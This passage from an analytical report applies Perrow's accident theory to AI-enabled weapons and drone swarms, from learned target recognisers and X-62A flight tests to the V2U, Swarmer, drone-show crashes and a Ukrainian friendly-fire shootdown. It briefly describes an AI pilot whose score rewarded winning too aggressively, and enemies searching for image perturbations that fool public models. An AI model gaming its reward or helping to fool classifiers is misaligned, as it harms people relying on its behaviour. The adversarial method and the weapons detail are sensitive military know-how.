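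The collision with the building was still a failure, since the drone did not reach the target. It looks like a component failure accident (medium confidence). The drone flew low among buildings, its navigation did not take it over one of them, and it hit a wall. Target selection, the feature that made the attack famous, may have played no part. A drone on a preprogrammed route could have hit the same wall. A pilot with live video might have avoided it, and might then have flown on to the tanks and killed more people.

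The drone's functions may have interacted in a hidden way. For example, the software might have recognised a tank behind the building, left a route that would have cleared the roof, and steered straight towards the tank. Recognition and navigation would then each have worked as designed, but their combination would have caused the crash. Investigators would need a record of the final seconds of the flight to tell this apart from an ordinary navigation error.

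## Machine-learned perception and control

The software on the Zaporizhzhia drones had learned its target categories from examples. To build such a recogniser, engineers feed labelled images into a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. A training procedure changes the settings until the network labels most of the images correctly, so nobody writes a rule that separates a propane tank from a garden shed. Engineers train control software by reinforcement learning, in which a program practises flying in simulation and receives a score for each attempt. Both kinds of component can make a weapon network more interactively complex even when nothing in it breaks.

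### Three claims about learned components

In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) call machine learning "profoundly fragile" in some respects and warn that it can fail unpredictably and cripple the systems around it. This warning contains three claims: learned components fail more often than other software, they fail less predictably, and their failures combine with other parts of a system in unplanned ways.

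Failures move a system to the right on Perrow's chart, towards complexity, only when they combine in unplanned ways. A recogniser that misses one tank in four is poor, but a crew that knows the rate can send another drone, and the failure then follows an expected sequence. Unpredictable errors matter more because Perrow counts limited understanding as a mark of complexity. But they don't spread to other parts of the system if a second sensor reliably catches them.

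### Confidence scores and distribution shift

A recogniser usually produces a label and a confidence score, such as "tank, 95 per cent". The score is indirect information, like the water-level reading that misled the operators at Three Mile Island. Many recognisers divide 100 per cent among the categories they were built with, so an object outside those categories can still receive a high score.

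A score can also be right in testing and misleading in use. In an invented example, a recogniser labels 95 per cent of tanks correctly and mistakes 5 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. If half the vehicles in the test are tanks, 95 per cent of its "tank" labels are right. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, only about 16 per cent are right. Each vehicle would still get the same score, because it looks the same as it did in the test.

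This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers use to build a system and the data it receives later. Weather, camouflage and new vehicle types can change the images themselves as well as the mix of objects. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher on military AI, who expects that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample used to develop an autonomous system.

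Distribution shift also affects rule-based systems such as Patriot, whose crews in 2003 expected heavy missile attacks but met mostly friendly aircraft. It is therefore good evidence that a weapon will make mistakes more often than it did in tests, but weak evidence that learning makes the weapon more complex.

### Altered images and missing rules

Someone investigating Patriot's misclassifications could at least look for the rule responsible. A neural network has no such readable rule, only settings that together turn an image into a label. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argue that users don't need a complete explanation, just as drivers don't need to understand a combustion engine. But users do need to know what will trigger an attack. That is fairly easy to know for a fixed gun that fires at incoming projectiles, and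 much harder for a weapon that uses a camera to classify vehicles.

An image classifier can fail because of a change that a person would not expect to matter. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes classifiers that gave a wrong label after someone changed a single pixel. One explanation is that classifiers use patterns that help to identify objects but that people can't see. Engineers can train a network to ignore those patterns, but it then becomes less accurate.

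Ordinary testing may miss such weaknesses. Williams and Yampolskiy also describe an experiment in which researchers searched for disturbances that would make a learned agent fail, instead of adding random noise. They found failures that random testing would almost never have produced. An enemy has every reason to search the same way, and can practise on a public model if the weapon's designers started from one.

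None of these experiments used a weapon's sensors, so they give no error rate for a seeker viewing a launcher under netting or through fog. But they strongly support the claim that learned recognisers fail less predictably than people expect. Whether these failures also interact with other parts of the system depends on who uses the recogniser's label. A person looking at the same picture would usually notice that the "launcher" was a lorry. But if the recogniser sends only the label to other weapons, their crews might treat it as a confirmed sighting.

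### Retraining for one target

Retraining can connect parts of a system that seem unrelated. Suppose an army's recogniser misses too many missile launchers, so engineers retrain it with more pictures of them. The table gives invented results for 100 test images of each type of vehicle, before and after retraining.

| Actual vehicle | Labelled tank | Labelled launcher | Labelled lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
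| Tank | 90, then 89 | 4, then 8 | 6, then 3 |
| Missile launcher | 5, then 3 | 70, then 90 | 25, then 7 |
| Civilian lorry | 2, then 1 | 3, then 14 | 95, then 85 |

After the retraining, the recogniser finds 90 launchers instead of 70, and its overall accuracy has risen from 85 to 88 per cent. But launchers look like lorries, and the recogniser uses the same settings to identify both, so it now mistakes 15 lorries for a tank or a launcher, up from 5.

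The change also affects people who had no part in the retraining. An officer who relies on the old figures when sending a munition over an area with 20 lorries expects one wrong match. The correct figure is now three, although the munition, search area and target list have not changed. In Perrow's terms, retraining has linked target recognition to mission planning, two subsystems that looked separate.

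Retesting every category would reveal the problem, and the officer could choose a different area. But testers can only test categories they have thought of. If the army had no pictures of farm machinery, this table would not show that the new recogniser mistook a combine harvester for a launcher.

Retraining can also change too little. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, discuss transfer learning, in which engineers adapt an existing network to a new task, for example by retraining a self-driving car's vehicle recogniser to identify military aircraft. This alters only a small part of the network, so Feldman and his co-authors expect weaknesses elsewhere in it to survive. Several weapons built from one public model could then share a flaw, which would be a common-mode connection. The paper presents arguments for this but no tests.

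### Learned flight control on the X-62A

The best-known tests of learned flight control use the US Air Force's X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 whose onboard safety pilots can disconnect the AI. In December 2022, AI programs flew it against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to intervene during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

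According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, an AI program had to win more than 90 per cent of its attacking matches and lose fewer than 10 per cent of its defensive ones to qualify for live flight. Test pilots still found it too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. The problem eased after engineers added a distance-based limit on closing speed to its training. The original score had rewarded winning without fully accounting for how a pilot would want to win.

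These results do not suggest that learned controllers fail especially often, although the tests took place under close supervision. A drop in performance outside simulation also need not mean more complexity, because a crew can plan for a drone that is consistently slower to settle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared several drone controllers using a measure that adds up tracking errors and gives later ones more weight. The total was 35 to 60 per cent higher in real flight than in simulation, but every controller still settled exactly on its target.

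### The loop between sensor and controller

The early X-62A flights did not test the connection between a controller and an onboard sensor. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that, as of May 2025, the aircraft still did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. When a controller relies on an onboard sensor, each turn changes what the sensor can detect, which in turn affects the next turn. This is one of Perrow's feedback loops, and it exists even if the sensor and the controller both work perfectly.

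Developers have since closed this loop on fighters. In 2025 an AI agent from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E and told the pilot when to fire (Helsing, 2025). Breaking Defense reports that in the third flight the agent flew against a real Gripen D and tracked it using sensor data. The X-62A followed in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, with an infrared sensor tracking a live T-38 jet. The company calls the agents reliable but does not say how many attempts failed, so its announcement shows that the loop can work but not how reliably.

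A test with a small aircraft is more informative because it went badly at first. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller trained in simulation to intercept another fixed-wing aircraft. In real flight, the controller had trouble keeping the moving target in its camera's field of view. When an attempt failed, the researchers could not tell whether the controller had behaved differently outside simulation or the perception system had failed.

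They tested the controller separately from the perception system by having the aircraft chase a virtual target, whose position came from software instead of the camera, in six engagements with a stationary target and eight with a moving one. The controller could now intercept, and its flying resembled the simulation. This is some of the clearest evidence for the claim about combinations, because the difficulty appeared when a controller that worked on its own had to rely on real perception. However, this was only one small project, and it does not establish whether the perception system was faulty or merely unable to keep up with the controller's manoeuvres.

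A controller that keeps learning while it operates can add a slower loop. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting", which engineers encountered in adaptive controllers in the 1970s and 1980s. These controllers continually updated an internal model of the machine they controlled. During long calm periods, the model drifted because the data varied too little to keep it accurate. The machine then suddenly began to oscillate, which produced data varied enough to correct the model, and the oscillation stopped. An operator would have seen a stable machine go wrong and recover for no visible reason. A controller whose settings stay fixed during a flight can't burst, which is a good reason to update weapons only between missions.

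The X-62A's next upgrade could give software more influence over the information it receives. According to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), the aircraft will get a new radar. An earlier Air Force request described machine learning that could control the sensors directly, including in modes that people cannot use. With such a system, a safety pilot would find it harder to judge whether a strange manoeuvre came from the flight controller, the radar settings or the target.

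### Safety filters and monitors

One answer is to surround a learned controller with conventional software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes tests of a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A. The filter repeatedly predicts whether a preset backup manoeuvre could still bring the aircraft to safety without breaking a limit on altitude, g-force or location. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre according to a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the pilot's command passes through unchanged, and at 1 the backup manoeuvre replaces it.

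In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the aircraft within its limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to violate them. The pilot was human, but Singletary and colleagues intend the filter to supervise AI controllers too. It would make one kind of failure much more predictable, since the aircraft should stay above its minimum altitude whatever the reason for a bad command, though it would not prevent a controller from selecting the wrong target.

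A filter also adds a second control that can interact with the learned controller. Near a limit, the aircraft stops doing exactly what the learned controller commands. If the controller was never trained with the filter, it might respond by commanding a harder turn, which would make the filter intervene more strongly. Engineers can reduce this risk by training the two together. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, extends Perrow's warning about backups to cover AI monitors and fail-safes.

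Monitors face a similar difficulty. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes more than 100 test points in which an AI agent practised evading missiles. Engineers could send updates to the aircraft within hours, and student test pilots gave feedback on software that checks whether an agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation. Such software can give early warning of distribution shift, but Williams and Yampolskiy caution that a misleading explanation can be worse than a fault warning with no explanation. They compare it to the conflicting pressure gauges at Three Mile Island.

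Maas adds that people may not recognise a learned system's near misses. If a munition hits the right launcher because it detected the shadow beside it, the strike looks like a success. The crew would have no reason to investigate until a similar shadow caused a munition to hit a lorry.

### When a learned recogniser simplifies a system

Machine learning can also remove complexity. A rule-based recogniser tends to acquire exceptions, such as rules for a vehicle in snow or one with its hatch open, and each new rule can conflict with the old ones. Forty rules make 780 pairs that could conflict. One network could replace all the rules and perhaps cope better with a case that falls between two of them.

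Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that older translation software worked in separate steps, with checks that could stop an error before it reached the next step. A single network now does the whole job without those checks. They consider current AI complex but not yet tightly coupled, and expect coupling to tighten as people connect more models together. A weapon that steers using the output of its own recognition model already has such a connection.

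Their case for complexity rests partly on the size of the language model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This is weak evidence, because a sophisticated component does not necessarily make a system complex in Perrow's sense. A huge network can be part of a fairly linear system if its output goes to one place and can be checked against an independent source.

A fixed gun that protects a ship from incoming shells might qualify. A learned recogniser could distinguish shells from birds, while a separate radar measurement ruled out anything as slow as a bird. Engineers would have to keep the network unchanged between full tests, and conditions at sea would have to resemble its training data. A camera-guided munition over a city meets few of these requirements, particularly if engineers retrain its network every few weeks and it has no second way to check a target.

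By Perrow's checklist, a learned controller that depends on the recogniser's output moves such a munition further right on the chart, toward complex interactions, than the recogniser does alone (low confidence, because few tests of the full loop are public). It has little effect on the munition's height, which represents coupling. The X-62A shares that sensor loop, but its safety pilots can disconnect the AI, so it is more loosely coupled than an uncrewed weapon with the same software would be.

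## Drone swarms

Each drone in a swarm adjusts its behaviour to what the others do, so the feedback loop between its sensor and its controller also runs through the other drones. A swarm's position on Perrow's chart depends on how the drones coordinate, how many of them affect one another, and what they share.

### Swarms and mass launches

UNIDIR's *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines a swarm by coordination towards a common goal and notes that in theory two robots could be enough. If an army launches 300 drones and each flies its own route to its own target, that is a mass launch, not a swarm. The light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones but arguably was not a swarm, because the drones followed a planned choreography and made no decisions of their own.

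One drone's mistake can change what the next one does in a swarm, but not in a mass launch. The drones in a mass launch may still share a software fault, as the salvo of camera-guided munitions could.

For *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, Bates and Quick (2025) interviewed at least a hundred experts and saw no evidence of a true swarm anywhere. They reserve the word for a group that keeps a shared picture of the situation and decides jointly, without a leader or central controller, which excludes a hundred drones under one operator. Bates runs a start-up that licenses software for this kind of joint control, so she has a commercial interest in a strict definition.

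RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence institute, calls current technology "single operator, multi-platform". It accepts that live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms to some extent, but finds that they have not been used on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes their use there as routine. Both accounts can be right, because most of the Ukrainian groups have only three drones. A group's place on Perrow's chart depends less on whether it is called a swarm than on whether one drone's output changes another's action, which can happen with three drones.

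### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four methods of coordination, from most to least centralised. Suppose ten drones find four missile launchers and have to divide them up.

- **A central controller.** Every drone sends what it sees to one planner, which gives each drone a target.
- **Squads with leaders.** The planner gives two launchers to each of two squad leaders, and each leader divides them among its own drones.
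- **Voting.** The drones exchange votes or bids, based for example on distance and remaining battery, until they agree who attacks what.
- **Simple local rules.** Each drone heads for the nearest launcher that no other drone seems to be approaching. Nobody assigns anything.

A central planner can reach a good answer quickly, but it needs a lot of radio capacity. Voting can work over weaker links, though the drones may need several rounds to agree. Local rules can work without radio if the drones watch one another, so an enemy can't jam their communications directly. Scharre's main reservation about full decentralisation is that people may not be able to predict what the swarm will do.

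Each method also fails differently. A central planner is a common-mode connection, since every drone depends on it. Squads are much like the modules Perrow favoured, in that losing a leader should affect only that leader's squad. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) describes a test of this kind of hierarchy on real flying and ground robots. After ground robots failed, the others stayed connected and completed the mission. The failure of a flying robot cut off some of the ground robots below it in the hierarchy, but the rest carried on.

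A swarm that decides by voting can lose a member with little effect, but a member that keeps sending false bids may distort the whole group's choice. In a swarm where each drone follows local rules, no program specifies the group's behaviour, so an investigator can't look it up afterwards.

Scharre did not use Perrow's chart, so the placements below come from applying Perrow's checklist to each method on its own, although UNIDIR expects real swarms to combine them.

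| Method | Interactions | Coupling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | Left of the middle: separate links, and a plan that operators can read | Tight: every drone waits for one planner and its radio | Medium |
| Squads with leaders | Near the middle | Looser: a failure can stay within one squad | Medium |
| Voting | Right of the middle: each result depends on many bids | Near the middle: the swarm can replace a lost drone but needs working radio | Low |
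| Simple local rules | Far right: group behaviour emerges from many small reactions | Near the middle: the swarm absorbs losses, but a wrong reaction can spread before anyone stops it | Medium on interactions, low on coupling |

Whether local autonomy loosens coupling in general is a larger dispute, and these rows don't settle it.

### Counting the interactions

A group of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interacting pairs if every drone can affect every other, but only *nk*/2 if each drone affects just *k* neighbours.

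| Drones | Pairs if all affect one another | Pairs with six neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Not possible |
| 25 | 300 | 75 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 1,500 |

Going from 25 drones to 500 multiplies the number of interacting pairs by 416 if every drone interacts with every other, but only by 20 if each interacts with six neighbours. Rules that limit drones to interacting with their neighbours therefore make large swarms practical. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) describes a robot swarm in which each robot broadcasts only its own identity and those of its immediate neighbours. Because only a limited number of robots can fit around any one robot, the load on each is the same in a swarm of 100 as in one of 10,000.

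Having fewer interacting pairs does not make the swarm predictable, because a change in one drone can spread to the others. If 500 drones fly in a honeycomb pattern, a change that starts in the middle can reach the edge in 13 steps, which takes under three seconds if each drone reacts in a fifth of a second. An operator who saw the whole swarm turn could not easily tell which drone had started it.

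Small differences between drones can also have large effects. In a hypothetical swarm of ten drones, each turns back once it has seen a set number of others do so. The first has a low battery and turns back regardless, the second needs to see one other turn back, the third needs to see two, and so on up to nine, so all ten go home. If the second drone also needs to see two others turn back, only the first goes home. A tester who examined the drones separately would find almost no difference between the two swarms.

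An article from Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, is more optimistic. It argues that a military swarm needs only navigation and rules for avoiding one another, and proposes the three steering rules that Craig Reynolds used to model flocks of birds: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' velocity and stay close to them. Controlling these rules in each drone would control the flock. This is plausible for the shape of a formation, which changes smoothly as drones adjust, but less convincing for attacks, where each drone either takes a target or leaves it and its choice can change what the next drone does.

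### The V2U's attack queue

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that Ukraine's military intelligence described publicly in June 2025. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as saying that the drone can search for and select targets autonomously, using a Chinese-made Leetop computer. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) is tentative about coordination, saying that the drone "may have a swarm capability".

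The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from *The Economist*, describes a swarm in which each drone's wings have a different colour that sets its place in a queue. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it attacks the red drone's target instead. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it then follow.

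A queue of seven drones links only six pairs of neighbours out of 21 possible pairs, yet a break in one link can affect every drone behind it. Suppose smoke hides the third drone from the fourth. If the fourth drone's software registers the drones ahead as gone, it may move up and attack a target that another drone is already approaching. The fifth, sixth and seventh would move up too. Several drones might then hit the same vehicle while other vehicles go untouched, even though every camera and motor worked. The program isn't public, so this is only one way the fault could develop.

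A queue of drones has limited slack, because a later drone can make up for an earlier one's miss. But the drones have only what Perrow calls indirect information about one another. If a later drone registers a hit as a miss, it can begin a designed-in substitution that isn't needed.

The colours are also useful under heavy jamming, since drones that recognise one another by sight don't need radio to keep their order. But smoke, fog or glare could disrupt their view of both the target and one another, which makes the camera a common-mode connection.

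Evidence from combat is thin. According to Calibre Defence, a Ukrainian observer reported that seven V2Us formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk on 24 May 2025 and then dived at cars and people in its market. At least one had coloured markings. These details suggest coordination, but an onlooker could not tell which drone was reacting to which, or whether the market was the intended target.

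### Pasika and Swarmer

Ukrainian companies have fielded two systems that leave more to the operator. One of them, Sine Engineering's Pasika, lets drones navigate on their own to a chosen area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator tells them to attack targets the operator has identified. A Ukrainian National Guard operator told *The Economist* that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that individual drones might have been too slow to stop.

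The circling matters most for Pasika's position on the chart because it gives the operator time to look again, pick another target or hold some drones back. That time ends when the batteries run down or the enemy starts shooting at the waiting drones, so Pasika is loosely coupled only for minutes. An operator facing a fast assault may use none of that time.

Swarmer's software leaves more of the attack to the drones. In its first reported success, one operator controlled a scout and two bombers, using the scout to find a target that the bombers then engaged automatically. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, reports that the drones can decide the order of attack themselves and adapt if, for example, one has a low battery.

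Aeronaut Media counts more than a hundred Swarmer operations in a year, mostly with three drones. Swarmer has also tested groups of 25, and control of more than 100. The record with three drones is weak evidence about 25, because three drones make three pairs and 25 can make 300. An operator can understand the order of attack at a glance when there are two bombers. If 25 drones were trading places as their batteries drained, the operator would see which drones had swapped but probably not why.

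In early 2026, some Ukrainian analysts told *The Economist* that they expected mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years. The main obstacle was the mesh network, in which every drone passes on data for the others. A mesh gives each message several routes, which is a form of slack, but the drones also compete for the same radio frequencies.

### The Swarm Forge trials

The Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme tests swarms from competing companies. In January 2026 it released a video of drones with explosives destroying three inflatable tanks at a National Guard base in Florida. The drones ran Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says Nemyx drones attack targets in order of priority, and if a drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target.

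InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article, describes a later demonstration on a farm in Maryland. An operator picked five spots on the camera image of an old British tank and pressed one button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank's side one after another with chalk charges. The operator had chosen each aiming point, so the drones had to coordinate their movements but not their choice of target.

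The trial in June 2026 was harder. Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that the Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 submissions to demonstrate or observe at Camp Blanding, Florida, from 22 to 26 June. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the operating area. A defence official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert. Human commanders rejected the targets.

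The recogniser and the boundary of the operating area should each have stopped this mistake before it reached a commander. Either the boundary did not apply to proposed targets, or it failed. The commanders provided slack by looking at the proposals and refusing them, which not every Patriot crew had the time or training to do. But this was a scheduled trial with no enemy. If 25 drones each proposed a target within a minute, one commander would have an average of 2.4 seconds per proposal.

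The official also said that the Pentagon planned to combine several companies' products as a "team of teams" because no single company could do everything it needed. This could stop one company's fault from disabling the whole swarm, but it would also connect programs whose developers had never worked together. A company's tests of its own software would not show how another company's drones reacted to it. A participant from another company said that getting the radio links right was already difficult.

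### Half-failed robots

Laboratory experiments offer better evidence on how a failure spreads, since researchers can break robots deliberately. Winfield and Nembrini examined roboticists' frequent assumption that swarms tolerate faults because they have many members and no leader. They listed the ways one of their robots could fail and traced the effect on the others. Most failures did little harm. A robot with a dead radio wandered off, and the others avoided it as they would any obstacle. The worst case was a robot whose motors had failed but whose radio still worked. The others counted it as a member and stayed near it, so it anchored the swarm.

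Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the effect of failures on ten small wheeled robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. No robot could sense the beacon's direction by itself. The group's movement towards it emerged from the robots' reactions to one another and needed at least five working robots. The researchers disabled one or two robots and timed how long the others took to get away from them.

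| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but live signals | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors but live signals | 1,279 seconds, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

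The partly failed robot delayed the swarm more than twice as long as the completely failed one because it kept flashing the infrared signal that the robots used to find the centre of the group. Working robots turned back towards it, and some stayed behind with it.

Adding robots made this worse. A larger swarm of this type moves more slowly and has further to travel to get clear of the failed robot, so its escape time grows in proportion to its size. It also has more robots that can break down. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing and that the swarm can escape if no more than a tenth of its robots have failed. The figures below follow from their formulas.

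| Robots | Time to escape | Failures expected meanwhile | Failures it can tolerate | Chance that it copes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |

If each robot ran for 24 hours on average before failing, a swarm of about 70 would be as reliable as a swarm of 20 with the original robots. But the model extrapolates from experiments with ten robots, and the exact limit applies only to this task.

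In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) accepts that adding robots cannot solve the problems that partly failed ones cause, and argues that a swarm must actively detect such faults. However, *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found in simulations of 5, 10 and 20 robots collecting resources that motor failures in open spaces often had little or no effect on the other robots. The swarm suffered when too few working robots remained or when others depended on the failed one. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) shows learned controllers reassigning search, relay and response roles after robots failed, but describes the trials as representative tests, not a worst-case guarantee.

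These experiments did not use armed drones, and fast aircraft would not get stuck around a stationary one. The equivalent danger is a drone that can still communicate but can no longer do its job. In a voting swarm, a drone with a broken camera might win the bid for a launcher but never hit it, while the others leave that launcher alone. If the drone had crashed and fallen silent, another could have taken its place. A swarm that reassigns targets only when it loses contact with a drone would therefore miss the broken camera, which is more harmful than a crash.

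### Drone shows and central control

Drone shows are a civilian example of controlling hundreds of aircraft from one place. They aren't swarms in UNIDIR's sense, but some of their technology is entering weapons. Swarm Defense (2026), a spin-off from an American light-show company, advertises coordination software that it developed for shows and says one operator can use it to control thousands of drones. Shephard's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom* reports that Swarm Defense has an order for 4,000 one-way attack drones.

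The best-documented accident occurred in Melbourne on 14 July 2023, when 427 of 500 drones fell into the harbour. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the official Australian report, describes a system with one laptop and one Wi-Fi network. Each drone followed its own timed route, as close as 1.5 metres to the next drone. None had collision-avoidance sensors, so safety depended on every drone keeping to its route and schedule.

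The wind limit was 15.6 knots. Ground-level readings before the show were 12 to 14 knots, and the pilot said that nobody had measured gusts at the height of the show. The laptop displayed the wind speed the drones encountered in flight, but the pilot did not know about this feature, which a software update had added. The laptop gave no alarm when the wind exceeded the limit.

The pilot gave the launch command at 6:30:15 p.m. Within about a minute, more than 120 drones had reported being out of position. The group still moved automatically towards the show area, where the wind was more than twice the limit. At 6:31:43 the pilot sent a command to hold position but had not selected any drones to receive it. A second attempt five seconds later worked. By then drones were colliding, and between 6:32:30 and 6:32:50 the laptop lost contact with almost 400 of them.

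The available commands left little slack. Sending every drone home at once would probably have caused more collisions, because the drones could not avoid one another. Some drones with serious faults tried to land directly below, which is sensible over a field, but they were over a harbour. The pilot could have stopped the show before the drones left the launch area. The operator later added several points at which crews decide whether to continue, and began sending up single drones to measure the wind.

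By Perrow's checklist, the show was tightly coupled (high confidence), and its interactions were near the middle of the chart (medium confidence). The drones flew close together and shared one laptop, and the pilot did not recognise a wind reading. The accident was mainly a component failure accident. Anyone who knew the wind speed could have predicted that such light drones would drift and, without collision sensors, hit one another.

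A drone show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 went wrong in a less obvious way. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* records that a drone seriously injured a child. According to WDBO's *NTSB report reveals what led to Lake Eola drone show mishap*, five of 500 drones did not accept their launch data five minutes before the start. The crew restarted the fleet, which seemed to solve the problem. But the launch settings file had not reached the drones, and DroneXL (2025) reports that the show's position was also seven degrees out of alignment. iHeart's *NTSB Out With Report On Orlando Holiday Drone Crash* (2025) adds that the safety boundary had a margin of five metres instead of one, and that the show was too close to the audience.

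Several small errors combined here, and one went unnoticed because the restart appeared to succeed. That is closer to a system accident, though confidence is low because the findings are preliminary. Similar cases keep occurring at drone shows. Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* that 89 of 1,000 drones fell during a display in Sydney in May 2026. Australian investigators opened an inquiry.

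### Expendable drones and slack

Supporters of swarms argue that cheap drones provide the slack that expensive weapons lack. A swarm that loses five drones can send five more, whereas a cruiser that loses its radar has no backup ship. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* reports that the Pentagon has ordered 30,000 attack drones, wants more than 200,000 by 2027 and hopes to cut the price from $5,000 to about $3,000 each.

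Spare drones loosen coupling when failures are independent. Suppose a mission needs ten of 25 drones to arrive, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being lost on the way. The chance that fewer than ten arrive is about one in 2,000. But if jamming breaks the shared radio link on one mission in ten, and the drones can't coordinate without it, the mission fails at least 10 per cent of the time, however many drones the army adds.

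A swarm without a leader has one fewer common-mode connection, but its robots still share software and often a radio frequency. Winfield and Nembrini claim that a swarm without a hierarchy has no common-mode failure point, but they analyze random faults in individual robots and treat design errors separately, as a harder problem.

Spare drones provide slack for the attacker's mission but do not protect anyone the swarm attacks by mistake. Suppose the software has mistaken a civilian lorry for a target, and each drone has an even chance of getting through. A single drone would hit the lorry half the time, but if three others can take over in turn, the chance of a hit rises to 94 per cent. Automatic replacement raises the chance that a mistaken strike will succeed as much as it does for a correct one, unless the loss of the first drone prompts somebody to check the target again.

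Both claims are therefore correct about different failures. A swarm of expendable drones can tolerate breakdowns and losses, while shared software and radio let one fault affect the whole group. These shared links matter more for accidental harm to civilians or friendly troops, so the placements below, which again use Perrow's checklist, give them more weight.

| System | Interactions | Coupling | Confidence |
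|---|---|---|---|
| V2U group attacking in sequence | Right of the middle | Tight | Medium on coupling, low on interactions |
| Pasika drones waiting for an order | Near the middle | Loose while they can keep circling | Medium |
| Swarmer, one scout and two bombers | Near the middle | Fairly tight once the attack begins | Medium |
| Swarmer, 25 drones | Right of the middle | Fairly tight once the attack begins | Low |
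| Swarm Forge drones with a commander's approval | Right of the middle | Near the middle, if the commander has time to check | Low |

The systems in the two Swarmer rows use the same company's software and differ only in the number of drones. Adding drones moves the system right on the chart, towards complexity, but hardly changes its coupling, because the time available to stop an attack depends on how soon the bombers strike and whether the operator can still reach them.

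## Whether local autonomy loosens or tightens coupling

Local autonomy is a weapon's ability to keep operating without outside instructions. Some analysts expect it to loosen coupling because the weapon depends less on the network, while others expect it to tighten coupling because fewer people can step in. In January 2026, Ukrainian interceptor drones destroyed a Ukrainian weapon with limited local autonomy, and the incident offers some support for both views.

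### The Switchblade over Ukrainian lines

The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition that an operator steers by radio. Ukraine's 63rd Mechanised Brigade published a video of its crews shooting down what it called a Russian V2U near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", recognised the aircraft as a Switchblade and asked those involved what had happened.

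Focus's *Пилоты сбивают дипстрайки* (2026) quotes his reconstruction of the shootdown. Another Ukrainian unit had launched the drone at an important target and had properly filed notice of the flight. On the way, a widely used monitoring system marked the drone as hostile. Ukrainian jammers then cut its radio link, and it flew back to a reserve point to regain contact. The jamming still blocked the signal there, so the drone circled. The interceptor crews saw a drone with a hostile label that seemed to be studying Ukrainian positions, and they shot it down.

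| Step | Link lost or no longer needed | Link created |
|---|---|---|
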